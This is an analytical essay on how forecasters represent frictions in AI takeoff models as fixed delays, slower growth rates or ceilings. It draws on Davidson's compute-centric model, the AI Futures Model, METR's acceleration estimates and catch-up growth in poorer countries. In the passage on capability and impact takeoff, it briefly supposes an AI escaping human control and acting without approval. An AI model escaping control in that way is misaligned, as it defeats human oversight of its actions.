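# Fixed Delays, Slower Growth Rates and Ceilings: Representing Frictions in AI Takeoff Forecasts

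## What takeoff forecasts predict and which frictions they leave out

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from one stated level of capability or impact to a much higher one, for example from being able to do a fifth of the world's office work to being able to do all of it. Several groups have built quantitative models of how long this might take. Most of these models assume that companies use better methods soon after inventing them and put new machines to work as soon as that would be profitable. Real projects also have to deal with construction times, regulators, safety tests and customers who change slowly. A friction is anything of this sort that makes AI progress or its effects slower or smaller than a model without it predicts. A frictionless forecast is a model's output before the forecaster adds the friction in question. Three simple ways to add a friction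 are a fixed delay, which moves the whole trajectory later; a slower growth rate, which stretches it; and a ceiling, which stops it short.

### What goes in and what comes out

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. A cognitive task here is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or in their head, and Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020.

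The model measures AI progress in "effective compute", the amount of calculation in the largest training run multiplied by a factor for how well the algorithms use it. Effective compute grows with better algorithms, chips that do more calculation per dollar, and higher spending. Because these quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every task needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In a rough calculation, human investment alone raises effective compute by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three) each year, so a 10,000-fold increase, or four orders of magnitude, takes about eight years. A more careful simulation of human investment gives about 12 years, and letting AI help with the work reduces that to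 about 5.

Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. They produce arrival dates, when stated milestones are reached, and a takeoff duration, the time between the milestones that mark the start and end of takeoff. The median arrival date for full automation was 2043. The median takeoff duration was 2.9 years among runs that reached full automation by 2100, with a tenth of those runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. (The undated *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years.) A shorter takeoff can come with a later arrival date. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson holds the difficulty of full automation fixed and shortens takeoff by two years, and full automation comes about three years later. With the difficulty fixed, a shorter takeoff means that the weaker AI that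 would have helped with the research also arrives later.

The AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, gives a range of dates with probabilities for each of several milestones. It first follows the automation of coding and then the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated Coder is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work and could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

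A simplified version of the forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were that the speed-up was 2x, that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder milestone corresponds to 20x. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. This calculation has no term for regulation, power shortages or cautious company boards. The full model adds trends in computing power and staff and the effect of AI on research itself, but its forecasts are explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters settled on that condition only in August. Until then, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,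 they had not thought much about whether their dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, and some of them had assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied.

The dates are also very uncertain even without added frictions. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, counts 33 parameters in the February version of the AI Futures Model and identifies one that could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version relies less on the measure behind that parameter. A friction that adds one year is small compared with a range of two decades, but much more significant compared with a takeoff that lasts three years.

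### The feedback loop

These forecasts predict fast growth because of a feedback loop in which AI output, such as research or income, goes into producing better or more AI. In Davidson's account of the research side, if AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, the human researchers have twice as much time for each remaining task, and total output doubles if AI at least keeps pace on its half. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). The gain can be larger because a company can run far more copies of an AI than it can hire people, but the unautomated tasks still limit the whole project's output. On Davidson's best guess about the strength of this limit, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2.

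Faster research lets AI automate the next set of tasks sooner, which speeds up research again. But each further improvement tends to need more research than the last. In Davidson's simulations, automation on net shortens the time between AI being able to do 20% of tasks and 100% of them by a factor of about 2.5.

Some direct evidence now exists on how strong the loop is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote its main estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*: Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They translate this into a 1.7-fold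 speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own forecasts had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

They therefore moved their dates, and all now expect SAR in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the updates go in the right direction but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings have no bearing on one important friction. METR measured the acceleration of AI research, but people who expect a long wait usually argue that the step from SAR to TED-AI depends on things outside AI research, such as collecting data in other fields. This objection seems right as far as it goes, because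 fast AI research is good evidence for an early SAR but weaker evidence for a short gap afterwards.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

All the milestones so far concern what AI could do. Davidson calls the growth of these abilities capability takeoff and the growth of AI's actual effects impact takeoff, and he expects them to proceed at different speeds. If developers can make AI do what people intend, he guesses it will take about three years to go from AI that could automate 20% of tasks to AI that could automate all of them, but about ten years to go from the actual use of AI in 20% of tasks to its use in more than 95%. Adoption can be slow, as with computers and the internet, which took decades to show up in economic growth. Workers and organisations that AI would replace will try to block it, and many people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to a system with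 a good safety record.

The gap could also close or reverse. A company might keep its best AI for its own research and release it only once it is superhuman, so the impact would come late and all at once. Very capable AI might also help its users get past the barriers, for instance by persuading regulators in good faith. An AI that escaped human control would act without waiting for human approval, and Davidson expects impact takeoff to be faster than capability takeoff in that case.

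Davidson's model leaves out most of these frictions. In its median simulation, one year before AI can automate everything, world output is doubling every 0.7 years. Davidson says such growth rates are very probably too high because the model has no lags in deployment.

However, the definitions of Davidson's milestones already include some adoption time. The milestones refer to tasks that AI could "readily" automate, which means that organisations could profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could finish them within one year if they made them a priority. If an insurer would have to spend three years rebuilding its systems before an AI could handle claims, those tasks would not count until AI was good enough to be integrated in a year or less.

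Predicting when AI will actually automate tasks requires adding some delay to Davidson's dates, because even an organisation in a hurry may need up to a year after the milestone. But a forecaster who takes a lag of many years from the history of computers and adds all of it will count some of the reorganisation twice. A forecaster can still add delay for organisations that are not in a hurry or are held back by law, because the definition does not cover it. The one-year limit also shortens the predicted takeoff. Weak AI usually needs more rebuilding around it than strong AI, so the limit raises the capability needed for the 20% milestone more than for the 100% milestone, which brings the two closer together.

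### Where frictions act

The table lists the main frictions that Davidson and the AI Futures forecasters discuss, by the part of the process each one affects.

| Friction | Acts on | Treatment in the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model before a better algorithm is of any use | Research | Davidson leaves it out; the AI Futures Model has included it since August 2026 |
| Gathering data and building training environments | Research | Davidson leaves it out; the AI Futures Model assumes that data keep pace with algorithms |
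| Moving staff to new work after AI takes over their old tasks | Research | Davidson assumes that it takes no time |
| Deliberate pauses and waiting periods | Research | Outside both baseline forecasts |
| Building chip factories and data centres | Chips and data centres | Davidson includes a delay before new chip designs reach production; the AI Futures Model takes the growth of computing power as an input |
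| Reorganising work around AI | Adoption | Davidson's definition allows up to one year |
| Regulation, resistance from workers, general caution | Adoption | Outside both models |

A friction's effect on takeoff depends on whether it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If hospitals take five years to adopt a diagnostic system, patients wait, but the company that made the system can keep using its AI for research. Davidson expects only short lags inside AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. A friction that does slow research has a larger effect, because a late result also delays the results that build on it. Companies can impose such a friction on themselves. Anthropic has announced that it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario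 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly small. Slow adoption can still affect the loop by reducing funding, because in Davidson's model faster economic growth pays for larger training runs.

Forecasters often correct for missing frictions by hand. Davidson stretched takeoff by about 30% to allow for lags and for work that his model skips. He also added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff of under a year, because progress might jump, and his final median stayed at three years. Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, worried about sequential research steps that nobody had thought to model. With 25% probability, he set a minimum of six months on the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. He also set maximum lengths in many of his simulations, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production,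 which would speed takeoff up. A frictionless forecast is therefore not an upper limit on speed, because it also omits some factors that would make takeoff faster.

### A running example

An invented forecast with round numbers makes it easier to compare the ways of adding a friction. Suppose a model without the friction predicts milestone A in 2 years and milestone B in 3 years, so the takeoff duration is 1 year. A and B can be any two milestones on the same trajectory, such as SAR and TED-AI.

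A fixed delay of one year moves A from year 2 to year 3 and B from year 3 to year 4, so the takeoff still lasts 1 year. Doubling the time everything takes moves A to year 4 and B to year 6, so the takeoff lasts 2 years. A ceiling between the levels of A and B leaves A at year 2 and prevents B for as long as it holds.

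## A fixed delay added to the whole forecast

The simplest way to add a friction is to assume that everything in the frictionless forecast still happens, in the same order and at the same pace, only later. Write x(t) for the level that the frictionless forecast gives at time t, for example the share of tasks that machines perform. A fixed delay of D years replaces it with

x_new(t) = x(t − D)

If the frictionless trajectory reaches some level in year s, the delayed one reaches it in year s + D. This holds for every level, so the delay doesn't change the takeoff duration. In the running example, milestone A arrives in year 2 + D and milestone B in year 3 + D, so they are one year apart whatever D is.

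A forecast that starts today also needs values for the first D years, because x(t − D) then refers to the past. Ord's *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory* treats a delay as a shift of the whole curve to the right, with a flat line for the first D years. That suits a complete halt, provided that nothing useful accumulates during it. If AI research stops for a year but chip factories keep producing, researchers return to more chips, and B may arrive less than a year late. Slow adoption needs no flat line, because organisations today use roughly what became available D years ago, so the curve for use already lags the curve for availability.

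### How falling costs produce a delay

A forecaster could simply pick a value for D, but it is better to have a reason to think that a friction delays everything by the same amount. Latham-Proença (2026) gives one in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The note compares poorer countries with the frontier, meaning the economies that automate first.

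Each task in the model has a difficulty κ, which is the same everywhere. Each country has a factor ω for how expensive machines are to use there. The cost of doing a task by machine, adjusted for quality, falls at a rate λ per year, so at time t it is κωe^(−λt). The cost of having a person do it is c, the wage divided by the worker's productivity. A firm automates the task once the machine is no more expensive than the person, which happens when κωe^(−λt) = c. Solving for t gives the date of automation:

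t = (1/λ) ln(κω/c)

Now subtract the date for the frontier (F) from the date for the poorer country (P). The difficulty κ cancels, which leaves

D = (1/λ) ln R, where R = (ω_P/c_P) / (ω_F/c_F)

R is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poorer country. Because κ has dropped out, firms there automate easy and hard tasks alike D years after firms at the frontier do, so the poorer country follows the same path with a fixed delay.

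If machine costs halve every h years, the formula becomes D = h log₂ R. For a country with a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, D = 3 × log₂ 10, or about 10 years. Costs have to halve about 3.3 more times before a machine that is already profitable at the frontier becomes profitable in that country.

High interest rates, tariffs, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers can all make R large by raising the cost of using machines, and low wages can do so by making people cheaper. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the blog post that the technical note accompanies, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. The worker costs $65,000 in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. If the robot cost the same in both places, R would be 32.5, and with a three-year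 halving time the delay would be 15 years. But wages exaggerate the difference, because R depends on the cost of a given amount of work. If the worker in Lilongwe did a third as much work, R would be about 11 and the delay about 10 years.

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not an independent estimate of the delay. Latham-Proença says that R cannot be estimated directly. The central value of 10 years is based mainly on how late each country adopted past technologies, as estimated by Comin and Mestieri (2017) in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* The tenfold disadvantage is a cross-check, and it could easily have been fivefold (7 years) or twentyfold (13 years). Because D depends on the logarithm of R, an error of a factor of two in R changes D by only one halving time.

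The derivation also works within a country. Suppose liability insurance and paperwork make an AI system cost a hospital twice as much as it costs an office that does similar work. The hospital then adopts the system one halving time after the office. If costs halve every year, the delay is one year, as in the running example.

### Steady growth makes a delay look like a loss of level

Suppose that x grows at a constant rate g, so that x(t) = x₀e^(gt). A delay of D then gives

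x(t − D) = x₀e^(g(t − D)) = e^(−gD) x(t)

The delayed quantity grows at the same rate g as the undelayed one, so it is always the same fraction of it. A delay of D therefore has the same effect as multiplying the level once by e^(−gD). If an economy grows by 2% a year, a 10-year delay makes it about 18% poorer at every date.

Economists have used this equivalence for decades. In the first of two models in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966), the technology in use is the best that was available some years earlier, and the lag is shorter where managers are better educated. Nelson and Phelps were thinking of American farmers, the more educated of whom tended to adopt new methods earlier. If the best available technology improves at a constant rate, the technology in use improves at that rate too, and education affects only its level.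 The same factor appears in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), where productivity depends on time only through t − D.

Because of this equivalence, a forecaster cannot tell from a smooth exponential trend whether a friction is a delay or a loss of level. The choice makes no difference while the growth rate stays the same, but it matters in a takeoff forecast, where the growth rate changes. Suppose two forecasters both observe that an economy growing at 2% a year is 18% below where it would be without some friction. One represents this as a delay of 10 years and the other as a permanent loss of 18%. If growth then rises to 18% a year and stays there, the 10-year delay eventually amounts to a loss of 83%, since e^(−1.8) ≈ 0.17, while the permanent loss of 18% becomes equivalent to a delay of only 1.1 years.

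### A constant delay can open a growing gap

Coefficient Giving uses a bicycle race to explain the effect of accelerating growth. Two riders 30 seconds apart stay the same distance apart on a flat road. When the leader starts downhill, the distance between them grows, although the follower is still 30 seconds behind and will ride down the same hill at the same speed.

In Latham-Proença's version the riders are two paths for the same group of developing countries. AI raises growth on one path immediately and on the other D years later. Let b(t) be the extra growth that AI provides in year t on the immediate path. Ordinary growth is the same on both paths and cancels, so the ratio of their incomes depends only on b:

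ln(income without delay / income with delay) = ∫ b(s) ds, from s = t − D to s = t

The gap at any time is the last D years of extra growth, which the immediate path has had and the delayed path has not. While b is rising, each new year adds more to the gap than the year dropping out removes, so the gap widens.

In the central scenario, the extra growth rises from 0 to 16 percentage points over 15 years, taking total growth at the frontier from 2% to 18%, and the delay is 10 years. With these settings, the model gives an income ratio of about 1.4 after 10 years, 2.7 after 15 and 4.4 after 20. From year 25 both paths receive the full 16 points, so the gap stays equal to 10 years of the full boost and the ratio stays at e^(0.16 × 10) = e^1.6 ≈ 4.95. In general, a full boost of b and a delay of D give a final ratio of e^(bD).

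Most of that fivefold gap comes from the size of the boost. Latham-Proença takes the 18% growth rate from another model's scenarios of full automation and does not offer it as a forecast. If AI added 4 percentage points to growth, the same 10-year delay would produce a ratio of about 1.5. A ceiling on automation would also reduce the gap. The direction of the effect is more robust, because it requires only that growth accelerates and the delay does not shrink.

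A fixed delay alone does not make the gap permanent. If the boost fades and frontier growth returns to normal, the gap closes completely, because the delayed path still has its fastest years to come. If the boost lasts, the gap stays the same, and if the boost keeps increasing, the gap grows. Coefficient Giving also considers a future in which poorer countries outgrow the frontier while growth stays high. That would require something besides a fixed delay, such as ideas that poorer countries can copy for free.

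The gap between the two paths widens even though the delay does not slow the takeoff. The delayed economy's growth passes through the same rates in the same order, over the same 15 years. Because it starts later, the economy is growing more slowly on any date between the start of the boost and year 25 than it would have without the delay. A forecaster who compared the two paths only by date could wrongly conclude that the friction had reduced the growth rate, and might stretch the forecast instead of shifting it.

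### When the delay does not stay fixed

The delay, D = (1/λ) ln R, and the length of takeoff both depend on λ, the rate at which machine costs fall. If costs fall twice as fast, it takes half as long for firms everywhere to get through the range from easy to hard tasks and for the poorer country to make up its cost disadvantage. Latham-Proença shows that the ratio of the delay to the length of takeoff depends only on R and on how widely tasks differ in difficulty, not on λ.

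A forecaster who expects a fast takeoff should therefore usually expect a shorter delay as well. Suppose costs fall three times as fast as in the central scenario. Takeoff then takes 5 years instead of 15, and the delay shrinks from 10 years to 3.3. With the same 16-point boost, the income gap ends up at a factor of about 1.7. Keeping the 10-year delay would give 4.95 again, but Latham-Proença calls the combination of a fast takeoff and a long lag "internally strained". The two could still occur together if takeoff is short because most tasks are about equally hard, so that firms automate them at nearly the same time. Costs then need not fall especially fast, and the delay can stay long.

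In two older models, the adoption lag also shortens when technology improves faster. Firms in Comin and Hobijn's model have to pay a fixed cost to adopt a technology, and the cost is higher for technologies closer to the frontier. They wait until the frontier has moved on far enough, which takes less time when it moves faster. Nelson and Phelps criticised their own fixed lag because it did not depend on how profitable the new techniques were. In their second model, the technology in use closes a certain fraction of its gap to the best available technology each year. If that fraction is 10%, faster improvement widens the gap in level but shortens the lag in time, from about 9 years when the best technology improves by 2% a year to less than 6 years when it improves by 18%.

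Other delays do not shorten just because the technology improves faster. If a law requires a 12-month review before a hospital may use a new system, the review still takes 12 months. The same goes for an electricity connection that takes four years to build, unless AI speeds up the construction. A forecast can consistently combine a fast takeoff with a long delay of this kind. Before adding a historical lag to a fast forecast, a forecaster therefore needs to know how much of that lag came from waiting for costs to fall and how much came from procedures and construction.

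The delays that Comin and Mestieri measured are also a poor guide because they belong to technologies such as tractors, telephones and the internet, which were useful but did not offer anything like 18% annual growth to a country that adopted them. Latham-Proença expects much larger payoffs to bring adoption forward where people lacked a good enough reason to adopt. Larger payoffs may do little where a country lacks power, skills or foreign currency, or where manufacturers sell their limited supply of machines to high-wage countries first. In the falling-cost model, adoption depends on when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, not on how large the profits are afterwards. This is only a weak defence of the historical numbers, because it assumes that adoption has no fixed cost. A firm that has to rebuild a factory before it can use any robots will do so sooner if the reward is larger.

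### Different delays for different milestones

Even a well-estimated delay may apply to only part of the trajectory. If milestone A is late by D_A and milestone B by D_B, the new takeoff duration is

(3 + D_B) − (2 + D_A) = 1 + (D_B − D_A)

The length of takeoff changes by the difference between the two delays. If A is 1 year late and B is 2.5 years late, A arrives in year 3 and B in year 5.5, so takeoff lasts 2.5 years. If A is 1.5 years late and B is 0.5 years late, both arrive in year 3.5. The second case resembles that of the company that holds back its AI until it is superhuman.

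Davidson guesses that capability takeoff would take about three years and impact takeoff about ten. A single fixed delay cannot account for the difference, because the last tasks would have to be delayed roughly seven years longer than the first.

Delays may also grow with the amount of computing power a project needs. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in the scale of computing lengthens the time between starting a project and deploying the product. If B needs a hundred times as much computing power as A, a forecaster who adds A's lead time to both milestones will put B too early and forecast too short a takeoff.

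For the poorer countries in Latham-Proença's model, the delay could shrink or grow during takeoff. Their economies have more farming and mining and fewer office jobs, and AI is likely to automate office work first. That would make the early milestones especially late, while the later ones might catch up somewhat. AI could also lower the barriers as it spreads. Coefficient Giving describes a chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find enough chemical engineers and gets the expertise from an AI instead. The cost disadvantage R would then fall during the transition, and the country would go through takeoff faster than the frontier did. But investors may move their money to the booming frontier economies. Interest rates in poor countries would then rise relative to those in rich ones, which would raise R. Each doubling of R adds another halving time, or three years in the example above, to the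 delay of the remaining tasks.

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the Coefficient Giving post, objected that many countries never completed the path. Much of the world still has not fully adopted electricity and computers, generations after they arrived. The few countries that did catch up often started with low-wage manufacturing for export, and AI might now automate that work. The post concedes in reply that it is probably too optimistic to assume every country eventually reaches the frontier's level of automation. If the shortfall is permanent, no finite delay D can represent it.

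In the falling-cost model, a friction is more than a delay if it slows the fall in costs. The time between automating an easy task and a hard one is (1/λ) ln(κ_hard/κ_easy), which depends on the rate λ at which costs fall but not on their level. A tariff that doubles the price of every machine therefore delays the whole process without changing this time. A trade ban that cut a country off from foreign improvements could instead halve the rate at which its machines get cheaper. Firms there would then take twice as long to get from the easy task to the hard one, doubling the length of the country's takeoff.

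## Slower growth rates

Some frictions slow every step of a process instead of postponing all of it by the same amount. The simplest way to represent them is to stretch the trajectory. Let the stretch factor k be the number of times longer everything takes, and count time t from the date of the forecast. The new trajectory is

x_new(t) = x(t/k)

If the frictionless forecast reaches a given level in year s, the stretched forecast reaches it in year ks. With k = 1.5 in the running example, milestone A moves from year 2 to year 3 and milestone B from year 3 to year 4.5, so takeoff lasts 1.5 years instead of 1. A fixed delay of one year would also put A in year 3, but it would put B in year 4.

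The formula x(t/k) comes from dividing the whole growth equation by k. In many growth models, the rate of change depends on the current level, so x′ = f(x). A friction that makes progress k times slower at every level changes this to x′ = f(x)/k. By the chain rule, the derivative of x(t/k) is (1/k) · x′(t/k), which equals f(x(t/k))/k, so the stretched trajectory solves the slowed equation. It passes through the same levels as the original, at 1/k of the speed. In a model with several quantities, such as algorithms, chips and money, the friction has to divide every growth equation by the same k.

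Under steady growth, a stretch lowers the growth rate from g to g/k, while a fixed delay leaves it at g. With k = 1.5, an economy that would have grown by 2% a year grows by 1.33%. After 10 years, it is about 6% poorer than it would have been, and after 50 years, about 28% poorer.

A forecaster also has to say when the slowdown begins. If it begins at milestone A, A stays in year 2 and B arrives in year 3.5. If it began a year before the forecast date and the forecast did not allow for it, A arrives in year 3.5 and B in year 5.

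### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied a stretch to their own scenario, *AI 2027*. Published in April 2025, it depicts a takeoff over the course of 2027, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the overall pace at roughly 65%.

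A pace of 65% corresponds to k = 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54. The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and 21 × 1.54 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after April 2025, which becomes about 51 months and gives July 2029. These dates match the range Lifland and Kokotajlo published, late 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff lengthens from 12 months to about 18.

The single figure hides large differences between the measures:

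- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after AI companies in the scenario reached that value.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run.

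A uniform stretch would have slowed all of these equally. The average also depends on the weighting. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preferred methods gave 58% to 66%. Taking the median of all the individual predictions gave 84%, which they considered a worse indicator. At 84%, takeoff would have run from about May 2027 to July 2028, ending a year earlier than at 65%.

They also expected growth in training compute and the research workforce to slow. Adjusting for this with the AI Futures Model moved the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030. Measured from April 2025, both dates are about 1.9 times as far away as in the scenario, so the result is still close to a pure stretch. But neither forecaster adopted it as his own view. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. That looks more like the scenario with a fixed delay of two years. Lifland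 expected full coding automation in the early 2030s and a two-year takeoff.

In July 2026, they raised the overall pace to about 75% because of more data. The same arithmetic then gives a takeoff from August 2027 to December 2028.

But Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment in November, five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which reaches this level in about April 2027. At a constant 75% of the scenario's pace, the real world would not have reached it until December 2027, 13 months later than it apparently did.

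The change is even more striking when measured by how much AI helps with AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally assumed it would at the scenario's starting point. By this measure, the real world had made no progress along the scenario's path by the end of 2025, then covered about two years of it in the next eleven months. The jump partly reflects better information, because the two estimates come from different methods and the forecasters had revised their view of early 2025 downwards. Even so, a pace of 65% or 75% doesn't describe either period well.

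### How solid the reversal is

METR estimates a twofold overall speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone are also compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Such a jump would be the opposite of a fixed delay, bringing all later milestones earlier by the same amount without changing the takeoff duration. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out, because adding the latest of them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

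Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress accelerated but disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Researchers also need R&D compute, the computing power on which they test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

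If AI multiplies research labour by some factor, the company has a strong incentive to multiply R&D compute by the same factor, because otherwise it could not test the extra ideas as quickly. If it does, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting acceleration (on a logarithmic scale) and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Dividing that 80% in the same proportions attributes about 44% of the total acceleration to AI and about 36% to R&D compute.

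The difference matters for the comparison with *AI 2027*. On the same logarithmic scale, 80% of a twofold acceleration is a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, while 44% is 2^0.44 ≈ 1.4. With 44%, the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Anthropic certainly had more computing power to distribute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this total includes the cost of serving customers and doesn't show how much went to research.

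Tadepalli's split assumes that Anthropic scaled up R&D compute in proportion. If each additional chip cost more than the last, or if taking chips away from customers was expensive, the company would have added less compute and AI would account for more of the acceleration. Whether the extra compute's contribution counts as AI's is also a matter of definition, because the company would have bought that compute in response to what AI could do. A company can copy AI researchers easily but has to find chips for their experiments, so a chip shortage or a compute cap would more easily slow an acceleration that relies heavily on R&D compute.

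### A pace that changes over time

Tadepalli's objection weakens the claim that reality has overtaken the scenario, but it doesn't restore the case for a constant multiplier. AI did little of the research in the early period, so the pace then mostly reflected how fast people and computing power were advancing. It was weak evidence of what would happen once AI contributed more.

A forecaster can allow for this by letting the pace vary. If p(t) is the pace at time t, the real world has by then covered

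τ(t) = ∫ p(s) ds, from s = 0 to s = t

years of the frictionless forecast, and x_new(t) = x(τ(t)). A constant pace of 1/k gives the ordinary stretch. A pace of zero for D years, followed by a pace of 1, gives a fixed delay. In the running example, a pace of two-thirds until milestone A and full pace afterwards puts A in year 3 and B in year 4, exactly as a one-year delay would. Early data showing a slow pace are therefore not enough to predict a long takeoff.

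Forecasters also can't safely extrapolate the faster recent pace. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Unless computing power grows faster too, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to sustain the new pace, and its contribution has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate further.

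### Slowing the coefficient or the exponent

"Slower growth" can mean two quite different things when there is a feedback loop. Take a simple model in which a higher level of AI speeds up further progress:

x′ = a·x^(1+b), with x = 1 at the start

The coefficient a is the growth rate at the start. The exponent b is the strength of the feedback: the growth rate at level x is a·x^b, so with b = 1 a tenfold rise in x makes the growth rate ten times as high. With b = 0 there is no acceleration and growth is exponential. For b > 0, the solution is

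x(t) = (1 − abt)^(−1/b)

which becomes infinite at time 1/(ab). Nothing real becomes infinite, so other limits must take over before then, but the date is a convenient marker for the end of takeoff.

Halving either a or b doubles 1/(ab). The table starts from a = 1 per year and b = 1 and gives all times in years.

| | Reaches x = 2 | Reaches x = 10 | Becomes infinite | Time left after x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
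| Original | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| a halved | 1.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| b halved | 0.59 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.63 |

Halving a stretches the timeline by k = 2, so every interval doubles. Halving b makes the first doubling take only 17% longer, but makes the period after x = 10 about 6.3 times as long. The larger late slowdown doesn't depend on the unrealistic infinity, since going from x = 10 to x = 100 takes 0.09 years in the original model and 0.43 years with b halved, almost five times as long.

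Doubling the length of every experiment halves a if nothing else changes. A friction lowers b if it grows along with AI's abilities, for example because more capable systems produce work that takes people longer to check. Such a friction is easy to miss early on. A forecaster who estimated k from the first doubling would get 1.17 and expect superfast growth after about 1.2 years instead of 2. They would also expect the period after x = 10 to last 0.12 years, about a fifth of its true length.

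### Computing power on its own calendar

A friction that slows research may not slow the construction of chip factories and data centres. Growth then depends on calendar time as well as the level of AI, so the growth equation is x′ = f(x, t). Slowing research by a factor of k changes this to x′ = f(x, t)/k. To stretch the whole growth path over k times as long, the outside inputs would also have to arrive k times more slowly, giving x′ = f(x, t/k)/k.

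The difference can be large. Suppose that research results arrive in proportion to computing power, which doubles every year whatever the researchers do. The total by year t is proportional to 2^t − 1, so in the running example milestone A requires 3 units of results and B requires 7. If a friction halves the results from each unit of computing power, researchers need twice as much cumulative computing for each milestone. A then arrives when 2^t − 1 = 6, in year 2.8, and B when 2^t − 1 = 14, in year 3.9.

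Takeoff lasts 1.1 years, hardly longer than before, whereas a stretch with k = 2 would have put A in year 4 and B in year 6. The friction acts almost like a fixed delay of one doubling time, because a loss of level is equivalent to a delay under steady growth. Halving the productivity of an input that doubles every year sets the researchers back by about a year. This example leaves out feedback from AI to research, which would increase the slowdown's effect.

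Real AI progress lies between the two cases, because some of its inputs respond to AI and others grow independently of it. Cotra, like Davidson, adds the growth rates of software and training compute to get the overall rate. She estimates that software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual to double that rate if compute kept growing at its usual pace. This implies that software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of the growth. A friction that halves software growth but doesn't affect compute growth therefore gives an initial k of 1.33 to 1.5.

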